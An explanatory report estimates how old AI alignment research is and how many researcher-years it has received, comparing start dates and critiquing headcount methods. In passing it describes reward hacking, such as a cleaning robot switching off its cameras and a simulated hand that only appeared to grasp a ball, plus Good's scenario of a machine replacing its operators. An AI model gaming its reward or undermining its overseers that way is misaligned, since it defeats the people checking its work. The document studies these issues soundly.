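# How old is AI alignment research, and how many researcher-years has it had?

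## What do a field's age and its researcher-years measure?

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. The field has few results that all its researchers accept. Research groups also build their agendas on very different formulations of the problem, according to *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*.

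One common explanation for the lack of agreement in alignment research is that the field is young and small, and many of its researchers arrived recently. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), put the number of alignment researchers at roughly 300, compared with 100,000 in machine learning as a whole. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI and its politics, estimates that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks in 2018 and six times as many by 2025. On this view, agreement should grow as more researchers spend more years on the problem, much as it did in other sciences.

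The rival explanation is that the problem is hard, perhaps in a way that extra people won't fix. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities start to generalise very widely, its alignment does not generalise nearly as well, and many of the properties that researchers had relied on break. He reviewed a range of research proposals to argue that the field was neglecting this. Researchers also can't experiment on systems that nobody has built. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

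Some researchers reject the pessimistic premise that both explanations share. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. They may be right. But informed people disagree this much about the same body of work because the field lacks a shared standard for judging it.

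Youth and difficulty may both help explain the lack of agreement in alignment research, and weighing them requires a comparison with other fields. If alignment has already received more work than other fields needed before their first agreed result, youth is a poor explanation. If it has received far less, the lack of agreement is weak evidence of difficulty, because an easy problem could look the same at this stage. Making the comparison requires deciding what to count.

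### What counts as alignment research

Alignment concerns a system's aims, not its competence or morals. Transformer gives two examples: an aligned system might be too stupid to do what its user asks, and a system that runs a phishing attack for a scammer is well aligned with the scammer.

Technical AI safety, the category most headcounts use, is wider than alignment. It adds interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness (keeping a model reliable under unusual or hostile inputs), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and related technical work, but leaves out policy. For instance, McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time people, and counted another 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work as a separate field. AI research as a whole is far bigger than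 either, and most of its money goes into making systems more capable and cheaper to run.

The border between alignment and the rest of technical safety is disputed. In *PSA*, a short forum post, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems well beyond human ability. They classed capability evaluations, risk assessments and "control" (ways of keeping a possibly misaligned system from doing damage) as indirect work. A commenter considering roughly the same group of people replied that a few hundred do direct alignment work. The commenter included research on aligning existing models, arguing that many of its techniques are likely to remain important for more powerful ones.

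So any figure for alignment's size needs to be labeled narrow or broad. Narrow counts include only people or papers devoted to alignment and closely related safety work. Broad counts add fairness, explainability, general robustness and part-time contributors. A broad count can make the field look well staffed while the number of people working on the problem that worries Soares hardly changes.

### The units

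Statistical agencies have standard units for research labour. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), an international handbook for measuring research and development, distinguishes headcount, the number of people, from full-time equivalents (FTEs). The World Bank's *Goal 9*, in a passage taken from the manual, defines FTEs as the hours people actually spend on research and development in a given period, divided by the hours that full-time work normally takes in that period. Four people who each spend half their working week on alignment are a headcount of four and two FTEs. The manual also separates researchers, who conceive or create new knowledge, from technicians and support staff.

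That ratio is hard to obtain because nobody records how many hours people spend on alignment research. McAleese estimated each organisation's full-time equivalents from its staff pages, LinkedIn and published output. He conceded that companies may employ many people who work on safety only some of the time, whose hours his count would miss.

A *researcher-year* is one full-time-equivalent researcher working for one year. Some sources use "person-years" instead and include engineers and inspectors. *Cumulative effort* is the total number of researcher-years since a field's starting date, and *calendar age* is the number of years since that date. Both depend on the starting date, and alignment research has several possible ones.

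In this report, *effective age* means cumulative effort divided by the current number of FTE researchers, which is not a standard statistic. It is the number of years today's workforce would need to repeat all the work done so far.

In symbols, let *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₜ be the number of FTE researchers in each year of a field that is *t* years old. Cumulative effort is *C* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₜ, and effective age is *E* = *C* / *n*ₜ. Since *C* / *t* is the average workforce over the field's life, the same formula also reads:

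*E* = *t* × (average workforce ÷ current workforce)

A field's effective age equals its calendar age if its workforce has always been the same size, and is lower than its calendar age if the current workforce is larger than the historical average.

### Two invented fields

Field A has had 50 full-time researchers for 20 years. Field B had 10 full-time researchers for its first 15 years, then got more funding and has had 170 for the last five.

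| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar age | 20 years | 20 years |
| Cumulative effort | 50 × 20 = 1,000 researcher-years | (10 × 15) + (170 × 5) = 1,000 researcher-years |
| Current workforce | 50 FTEs | 170 FTEs |
| Effective age | 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 years | 1,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 5.9 years |

Both fields have had 20 years and a thousand researcher-years, but 85% of the work in Field B was done in the last five years. Most of Field B's researchers have never seen a colleague's idea proposed, criticized and then replaced.

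Calendar age is a good guide to how much work a field can have done in sequence. Ten two-year experiments take 20 years if each one can't be designed until the previous one is finished, even with 170 people. Training students and waiting for critics to find flaws in an argument are slow in the same way. But calendar age doesn't show whether anyone was working in the field. If a field's only researcher in its first decade was a part-time philosopher, that decade still adds ten years to its age, though the field learned little in that time.

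Cumulative effort fixes that, but it adds unlike things together. If two groups each spend a researcher-year proving the same theorem without knowing of each other, the total rises by two researcher-years even though the field gains only one theorem. The total also counts a year of confused searching the same as a year spent on a well-posed question with good tools. Whether to weight some years more heavily is a separate problem, and a serious one for alignment because the available AI models have changed so much.

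Unlike the other two measures, effective age reflects how recent the effort is. It is also the easiest of the three to misread, because it divides by the current workforce. If Field B lost its funding and shrank back to 10 people, its effective age would rise from 5.9 years to 100 without any new discoveries.

When a field grows at a steady rate, its effective age levels off. Suppose a workforce grows by 20% every year. If this year's workforce counts as 1, last year's was 1/1.2, the year before's was 1/1.44, and so on. That series never adds up to more than 6, so the field's effective age is about 5.8 years after 20 years and just under 6 after 40 or even 100. This matters for alignment because McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to technical AI safety, and he accepts that his method overstates the early years, which would make the real rate higher. A low effective age therefore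 shows that a field has been growing fast, but not that it has had little time or little work. Anyone arguing that a field is young also needs its calendar age and its total researcher-years.

### Why compare fields at their first consensus finding?

Whether a thousand researcher-years is a lot or a little depends on how many another field needed to reach a comparable point, and the choice of point can produce almost any answer. In the comments under McAleese's count, one contributor gave two extremes, one FTE (Newton) for the law of universal gravitation and about 400,000 for the Apollo programme. The contributor used ChatGPT with web search for these estimates, so they are rough at best. Better figures still wouldn't make the comparison valid, because Newton inherited a mature astronomy and Apollo was an engineering project with a fixed goal that everyone could recognise once it was met.

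The history of science suggests a better point. Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. According to the short explainer *Pre-paradigmatic*, they mean that it has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn's paradigm is a scientific achievement that a whole community recognises and uses for a time as its model of good problems and solutions. Before its first paradigm, a field has only separate schools, with no model that they all accept.

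Optics before Newton had several competing schools. One held that light was particles coming off bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that the eye itself sent something out. Each school emphasized the phenomena that suited its own theory. Writers on optics could take no common beliefs for granted, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and they often wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists who made real contributions, but he thinks their combined work fell short of a science.

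His fuller example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as important experimenters. Some took attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as the basic facts and treated repulsion as a side effect. Others gave repulsion equal standing. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining either attraction or repulsion. But this idea led several of them to try bottling the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge, in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining how the jar worked did more than any other argument to win the next generation over to his theory, even though the theory couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

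Franklin's explanation of the jar is a fair example of a *consensus finding*, a substantive result that rival schools accept and build on without arguing for it again. A consensus finding is more modest than a full paradigm, and the schools can still disagree about other questions. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians stayed divided for years. But they had concluded that no experiment could separate the two versions, and both camps kept using Franklin's work.

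The first consensus finding is a useful point at which to compare fields because a researcher-year tends to produce more progress after it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers in the pre-paradigm stage put much of their energy into arguing over fundamentals with other schools, so even progress within a single school is difficult. Once they share a result, they can stop defending their starting points and take on narrower, more exacting work, and results begin to accumulate. The total researcher-years before the first consensus finding therefore measure how much work it took each field to reach common ground. Alignment can be compared with other fields on this measure even if it hasn't matched their later achievements. Whether alignment already has such a finding depends on its results and can't be determined by counting researchers.

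Kuhn's account has limits here. He called his division between pre- and post-paradigm periods "much too schematic", and he admitted that tying a long episode to a single name such as Newton or Franklin was a simplification, so any date for a field's first consensus finding is approximate. He also drew his cases from the physical sciences, whereas alignment is partly engineering, and engineers can agree that something works while disagreeing about why.

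Kuhn also gave no timetable for acquiring a paradigm. He wrote that optics went from remote antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century without one generally accepted view of light, and he left open whether parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all. Calling alignment "pre-paradigmatic" is therefore more a hope that a paradigm will come than a diagnosis. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* reports that some people prefer "non-paradigmatic", because the problem may never be definite enough for researchers to converge. A field like that would never reach a first consensus finding, so it would be missing from any list of fields that did.

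## When did alignment research begin?

People who call alignment a young field usually have the language models of the 2020s in mind. People who call it old are thinking of a nonprofit from 2000, or of a magazine-length article from 1960. Depending on who is right, the field's calendar age in 2026 is anywhere from 6 to 66 years. The dates differ because people disagree about what a field needs before it exists, and there are at least four plausible requirements:

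- Somebody has stated the problem clearly enough that later researchers recognise it as theirs.
- A continuous community of people earns a living by working on it.
- There is a research agenda that experiments can test.
- Researchers have access to the systems that the problem is about.

One person can state a problem, perhaps in an afternoon, so this adds almost nothing to a field's cumulative effort. Researcher-years start to accumulate only once there is a community of paid researchers. Experiments matter because they can show that a school of thought is wrong even when its members won't admit it. Requiring access to the systems being studied would be odd in a science like botany, where researchers always had plants, but alignment researchers spent decades working on machines that nobody had built.

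### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the alignment problem in nearly its modern form in a December 1959 lecture. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), begins with checkers programs that learned from earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat their programmer, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

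Wiener worried that such machines would pursue their literal goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. A machine trained on war games could win on points but lose the country if the scoring rules left out what the country wanted. He also worried that machines would act too fast for people to find out in time that they should press the off switch. He compared these people to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about where his legs are. If we can't step in in time, he concluded, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

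That is a strong case for 1960, because an alignment researcher today would say both worries describe the job. But Wiener had no method for checking a machine's purpose, nobody worked on the problem for a living, and the learning machines of the time played board games.

A date based on the first statement of the problem also keeps moving earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, starting in 1863 with the writer Samuel Butler, who expected machines to replace people as the dominant beings on Earth and wanted every machine destroyed. In 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Both men predicted a loss of control, but in these passages neither asked how to give a machine the right aims. The statistician I. J. Good raised that question in 1959. He wrote that a good enough machine could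 design a better one, which would set off an "explosion", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener is still the better candidate because he explained how the aim could go wrong, but the two are only about a year apart, so choosing between them makes little difference to the date.

Good is better known for *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which bibliographies date to 1965 or 1966. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design its own successors and leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is the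 alignment problem, and Good doesn't explain how to do it.

Good (1970) returned to the subject a few years later and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. According to Muehlhauser, Good hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. He had also seen that cutting the power might fail, since a clever machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid and later replace them with robots. People would have to focus on the machine's motivation instead.

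The proposal is decent evidence that no such group existed in 1970. Muehlhauser's timeline, which he calls incomplete, also records none before it ends in 1993. Its later entries are scattered essays and novels, and a mailing list where unpaid enthusiasts argued. Wiener and Good were precursors who described a problem that almost nobody was working on at the time.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. MIRI claims to have been the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem. That claim is the best argument for dating the field from 2000, since the institute has existed ever since and the paid community can be traced back to it without a break.

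MIRI's founding in 2000 is a poor start date for alignment research because the institute's original goal, according to its own history, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists among its early projects a programming language, Flare, meant to help create a superhuman AI. The institute made AI risk its main focus only around 2005. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from Good's intelligence explosion.

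A better choice is 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, nearly 300 pages on how to design a benevolent AI. He defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit people and don't harm them, by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He ruled out solutions that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such solutions would fail as the AI improved. He also told designers to assume that they couldn't forcibly constrain the AI.

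Most of the book is about how to structure an AI's goals. In one proposal, "external reference semantics", the AI treats its present goals as an approximation of something outside itself that it is still learning about. A programmer's correction then counts as evidence about the real goal, so the AI has no reason to resist it. The book also covers "wireheading", where a system tampers with its own measure of success instead of doing the task.

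This was recognisably technical alignment work by someone whose institute existed to publish it, and some later tallies of the field's effort start counting here. But nobody could test the proposals, because they assumed a companion theory of how to build an AI, and nobody built one. The theory could change only when its author had another idea. When Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim for, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he joked that the text shouldn't become badly obsolete until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and a later note adds that it took two days.

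The community was also small. Between 2004 and 2009, the institute started an annual conference, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor, according to Timelines Wiki. Yudkowsky spent much of 2006 to 2009 writing a long series of blog posts about rationality. The series probably recruited many of the people who later did alignment research, but little of it was alignment research. The institute switched from outreach to mathematics in 2013.

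### From agendas to experiments

In 2014, Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out an agenda for the mathematical work in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, written for MIRI. They asked, for instance, how a system should reason about logical facts it hasn't had time to work out, how it could trust a successor smarter than itself, and how to build a system that doesn't resist correction. This line of work became known as agent foundations. Its researchers could make progress without an AI system to study, which was an advantage in 2014. But this also meant that a theorem could be correct and have no bearing on the systems companies later built.

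Amodei, Olah and colleagues took the other route in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They picked five problems that machine-learning researchers could work on at once, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because nobody penalised it for side effects.
- It might hack its reward, for example by shutting off its cameras so that it can't see any mess.
- Its owner might not have time to check its work often enough, a problem the paper calls scalable oversight.
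- It might try out something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in an office might be unsafe on a factory floor.

The paper suggested experiments for each problem. Closing your eyes to the mess is the same problem as the bottle factory, but small enough for a graduate student to test a thousand times.

In the same year Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its best-known early idea is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (also called an assistance game), in which a person and a robot get the same payoff but only the person knows what earns it. The robot therefore does better by watching, asking and, under some assumptions, letting the person switch it off, because the person's attempt to do so is evidence about the payoff. This was a formal but partial answer to Good's worry about the power supply.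 The idea builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour. *Positive AI* (2023) traces that method to a paper Ng and Russell published in 2000. One of the main methods behind alignment research therefore came from ordinary machine learning, in the same year that Yudkowsky was founding an institute to speed up AI.

Then came *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and someone normally has to write the reward as a formula. Christiano and colleagues learned the reward from people instead:

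1. The system acts, and the software cuts its behaviour into short clips.
2. A person sees two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.
4. The system trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips to compare.

Step 3 needs a link between rewards and choices. If *R*(A) is the total reward that the model predicts over clip A, then:

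P(person prefers A to B) = exp *R*(A) ÷ [exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B)]

If clips A and B have equal predicted reward, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at one half, and this probability rises as A's predicted reward increases relative to B's. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. With human judgements on less than 1% of its interactions, the system learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks without seeing the true score. From about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. But a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Wiener had warned about getting a "colorful imitation" of the purpose we wanted, and researchers could now produce one at will and try to fix it.

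Funding grew in the same years. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest early donor, increased its funding for technical safety from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. By then, people could do alignment research at several institutions with different founders and philosophies.

A strong candidate for the start of alignment research is 2016 or 2017. By then the problem had been clearly stated, people were being paid to work on it, and there was an agenda that experiments could test. One objection is that the experiments used Atari-playing agents, which had no concept of an overseer, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about systems that do. The date also somewhat favours prestige, because it starts when the famous laboratories joined and leaves out everyone who was already working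 on the problem.

### Language models

Researchers gained access to more relevant systems around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks from written instructions. Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the 2017 method to summarization. They trained a reward model on people's ratings of summaries, then trained a language model to score well on the reward model. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) takes this as the typical setup for its discussion. It also reports that fears about artificial general intelligence had motivated alignment research, but its arrival remained speculative, so most researchers were working on tangible problems with existing technology, above all language models.

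The argument for 2020 is that researchers had general-purpose models to study for the first time. They could now test whether a model misleads its user, rather than only argue about whether a future agent would. New kinds of work soon followed, including control and more detailed interpretability.

I don't think 2020 works as the start of the whole field, though.

Its standard method was already three years old, and the people using it had held alignment jobs for longer than that. Language models also may not be the systems the alignment problem is about. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, the systems that matter are those that have gone through it. In that case, researchers either still lack access to those systems or haven't had it long enough to build a field.

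| Candidate date | Age in 2026 | Problem stated | Continuous paid community | Agenda open to experiment | Access to the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | 66 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good, 1965 | 61 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | 26 | Yes, by others | An institute, but with a different goal | No | No |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | 25 | Yes | Barely | No | No |
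| MIRI's agenda, 2014 | 12 | Yes | Yes, but small | By proof only | No |
| *Concrete Problems* and the Berkeley center, 2016 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with results | Only small agents |
| Language models, 2020 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if language models count |

### What later researchers kept

A late start date, such as 2016 or 2020, would be easier to defend if each generation of researchers had discarded the previous generation's work. The earlier years would then belong to a different field that failed.

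The early ideas have lasted fairly well. Wiener's gap between the stated purpose and the real one is still the usual way to introduce the subject. Good's intelligence explosion became the Singularity Institute's central concern, and wireheading is still studied in research on systems that tamper with their rewards. Yudkowsky's book includes the idea that a machine should be unsure of its own goals. Assistance games later expressed that idea mathematically, though Russell could have reached it through his own work on inverse reinforcement learning. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, still gives cooperative inverse reinforcement learning its own section in the chapter on learning from feedback.

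The early designs did much worse. "Shaper/anchor semantics" and "causal validity semantics", which fill dozens of pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, have no visible place in current work, and neither does Flare. The term "Friendly AI" gave way to "alignment". Control researchers even drop Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI, at least for models that are weak enough.

A dataset compiled in 2026 to track these changes across the field has 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as papers, grants and the founding of organisations. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations and broad philosophical work on global risks, falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety rises to about 60%. This could look like one field replacing another.

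The dataset's author warns against reading it that way. Event counts measure "collection density", meaning how thoroughly someone gathered the records, and the recent years, drawn from live primary sources, are recorded in far more detail than the early ones. The 2005–2013 period has only nine events, so 67% is six events. The last period has 82 events, excluding grants, and 6% of those is about five. On these figures, work on foundations hardly shrank while other work grew. The early record is also clearly incomplete. It contains no publications before 2013, although Muehlhauser cites papers on AI risk by Yudkowsky from 2008 and by the philosopher Nick Bostrom from 2012. It also omits *Creating Friendly AI*, because it begins in 2005. The dataset is useful for tracing the order in which research directions appeared, but it can't show how much work went into each.

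Reward modelling developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies adopted as a standard way to train commercial language models, but the event log has no separate entry for it after the 2017 paper. Preprints matching a set of related search terms rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Broad search terms and the general boom in AI papers inflate that growth, but the upward trend is clear enough. *Positive AI* cites RLHF as a successful example of technical alignment work. The dataset's author thinks it stopped being a safety topic because it succeeded and became part of ordinary machine learning.

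Alignment research looks less productive than it has been because once a method works well enough, people stop counting it and its users as part of the field. This also makes alignment researchers harder to count. Someone who tunes a chatbot with RLHF in 2026 is using an alignment technique, but a narrow count of alignment researchers would exclude them, while a broad one might include them.

The only agent foundations event after 2021 is from 2024, when MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. The problems in the 2014 agenda were still unsolved, and MIRI had concluded that it would run out of time to solve them.

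In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected the field's existing writing and used software to sort it into groups, without fixing the categories beforehand. This produced five clusters: agent alignment, foundations, tool alignment, governance, and value alignment, which is about extracting human preferences. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) matches agent alignment to representative work on reward learning and assistance games, foundations to theories of agency and decision-making, and tool alignment to language models, interpretability and scalable oversight. Kirchner and colleagues identify foundations as the field's historical origin and found that several subfields emerged in parallel.

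That fits a field that grew around its older work better than one that replaced it. Their method can't show which happened, because it groups texts by similar language, whether or not one author built on another. Their collection also stops in 2022, before most of the work on today's language models. The divisions have changed since then. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) still calls the field "nascent" and describes a deep split between researchers who study models' behaviour and researchers who study their internal representations, with little communication between them. Both groups work on trained networks, so this division isn't left over from 2001.

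The problem and some of the concepts carried over from one period to the next, while most of the methods changed between 2016 and 2020. This was a major break in how people work, but it did not create a new field.

### Mendel's 34 years

The start of genetics is also hard to date, though the case is simpler. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each reported similar results and acknowledged that Mendel had found them first. Within a few years, geneticists had a community and a name for their subject.

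Genetics made almost no progress in the 34 years after 1866, but almost nobody was working on Mendel's results, so the delay is very weak evidence that heredity was an exceptionally hard problem. Dating alignment research from 1960 could lead readers to mistake an even longer period of neglect for evidence that alignment is exceptionally hard.

Mendel has a stronger claim to having started genetics than Wiener has to having started alignment research, because Mendel had a method and data, and lacked only colleagues, whereas Wiener had only given a warning. Alignment also developed in a different order from genetics, with a funded institute years before it had experiments. People were working on alignment from 2001 to 2016, though perhaps not on anything that could have settled their disagreements. A defender of the "young field" explanation therefore can't leave those years out on the grounds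 that nobody was working, as they could with the decades when Mendel's work was neglected.

The historian Robert Olby argued in *Mendel No Mendelian?* (1979) that Mendel was trying to understand hybrids, and that later geneticists read their own questions back into his paper. Alignment researchers can do the same with Wiener's article. It also discusses slavery, nuclear war and the slow pace of science, and it looks like a founding document of alignment partly because alignment researchers were looking for one.

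The best starting point for counting researcher-years is 2001, because that includes the first sustained technical work. Starting in 1960 would add four decades to the field's age but almost nothing to its total effort. For judging how long experiments have had to bring rival schools into agreement, 2016 is fairer. Any criticism that alignment researchers have failed to agree after 25 years should allow for the first 15, when they had almost nothing to test their ideas on. But calling the field only ten years old leaves out the researchers who were paid to work on it before 2016.

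## How many people work on alignment, and how were they counted?

McAleese's counts of the field are still the most detailed public ones. He put technical AI safety at about 300 FTEs in 2022, and his later *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put it at 600. Both figures come from a spreadsheet of organisations and one person's guesses about who works at them. That's a reasonable way to start, but the guesses and the arithmetic both introduce errors, some of them large.

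### The roster method

McAleese built his 2025 count in five steps:

1. He listed the organisations that do technical AI safety. He found them with an AI search tool, Gemini Deep Research, and then visited their websites himself.
2. He estimated the FTEs at each one from public sources such as LinkedIn. He calls the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess".
3. He recorded the year each organisation opened and, for a few, the year it closed.
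4. For every year from 2010 to 2025, he added up the staff of the organisations open at the time.
5. He fitted a curve to the yearly totals.

The LessWrong version counts 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations, while the Effective Altruism Forum copy counts 620 at 68. Most of the gap probably comes from Apart Research, which runs hackathons. McAleese had entered it twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader noticed, and the LessWrong table now has a single row of 30.

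An exponential curve fitted the yearly totals best. On that curve, FTEs grew by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. The number of organisations grew by 24% a year. Growth was slow until about 2020 and much faster afterwards.

McAleese's separate count for policy, governance and advocacy rose from about 100 FTEs in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, but the later figure may be too high. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. McAleese accepted that he may have overestimated the FTEs at some of the organisations he counted.

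The lists behind the 300 and 600 figures differ in what they cover, so the apparent doubling is not a like-for-like comparison. In 2022 McAleese's point estimate for technical work was 277 people, with a range of 99 to 558. This included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and students, whom he found among those posting their work on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The 2025 roster has no equivalent row, so it leaves out most people who work alone.

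The roster also includes groups that an alignment researcher might not recognise as colleagues. It lists 20 FTEs at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, twice as many as at Russell's center at Berkeley. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech used the Stanford center as his example of a group that studied relevant topics without mentioning alignment.

Each organisation on the roster has a category, so leaving out some categories gives a rough count for a narrower definition of alignment. Evaluation groups account for 100 of the 604 FTEs: 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 31 at the nonprofit METR and 19 at Apollo Research. AI security companies and a forecasting group account for another 26. Excluding all of these leaves 478 FTEs. Excluding interpretability as well leaves 356, but that omits too many people, because McAleese gave Anthropic the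 single label "interpretability" and all 40 of its researchers are therefore excluded. Agent foundations, the mathematical work that MIRI's 2014 agenda set out, has 8 FTEs at three small organisations.

### Why the early years come out too high

The 2025 model gives each organisation its present size in every year since it opened. DeepMind has 30 safety researchers on the roster and opened in 2010, so the model puts 30 safety researchers there in 2010, when the company had only just started. (For organisations that closed, the model uses a single size for their whole life.)

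A reader who had been around the field in 2015 objected to McAleese's total of a little over 50 for that year. He would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI, and he asked whom McAleese was counting. His category may even have been broader than McAleese's, since research on existential risk can include strategy as well as technical work. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and attributed the error to his assumption that each organisation's size stayed constant. He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started at one FTE and grew linearly, though that would be wrong for groups that grew quickly and then stopped.

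His suggestion is easy to try on the roster's five entries for 2015. The last column of this table is calculated as if each entry had one FTE in its founding year and grew to its listed size by 2025, or by 2024 for the two that closed that year.

| Entry | Founded | FTEs in 2015, constant size | FTEs in 2015, straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | 10 | 5.7 |
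| DeepMind | 2010 | 30 | 10.7 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist | 2011 | 1 | 1.0 |
| GoodAI | 2014 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Total | | 56 | 25.4 |

The straight-line total fits the reader's memory well, but the straight-line assumption also changes the growth rate. Growing from 56 FTEs in 2015 to 604 in 2025 takes 27% a year, while growing from 25 to 604 takes 37%. The extra 30 or so people in 2015 hardly affect the field's total researcher-years, but they roughly double the starting figure for the growth rate. McAleese's work shows the same effect. His 2022 model, which assumed straight-line growth, had the number of researchers rising 28% a year, against 21% in his 2025 model, although the two also cover different periods and organisations.

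The model's figures for 2016 can be checked against a count from the time. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, put MIRI at seven research fellows at the end of 2016. It estimated three to four FTEs at DeepMind, most of whom had only just arrived, and between 0.5 and 1.5 at OpenAI. That makes about 12 people at the three organisations, compared with 55 in the constant-size model. Assuming straight-line growth instead would still give too many safety researchers at DeepMind in 2016, about 13. The post's DeepMind estimate came from informal hiring information that the company hadn't confirmed, but an error of one or two people wouldn't explain so large a difference.

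The field was larger than those 12. According to AI Impacts, more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme by 2016, many of them small academic projects funded by grants from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. In 2014, almost all the work took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million. On the crude assumption that all of that money paid for staff at $100,000 each, it would have covered about 18 people, including philosophers and office managers.

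Spending grew to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. This near-quadrupling overstates the growth in the number of researchers, because several had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and the post assumed that an industry researcher cost $300,000 a year. Under that assumption, the estimated cost of a lightly funded researcher could rise about tenfold when they joined OpenAI.

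There is less data for the next few years. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours wrote in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, later put the 2017 figure at about 30. Transformer estimates that there were about 100 full-time researchers in 2018. Leech counted 94 people who posted on the Alignment Forum between late 2018 and 2020, and knew of 37 who worked on alignment full-time.

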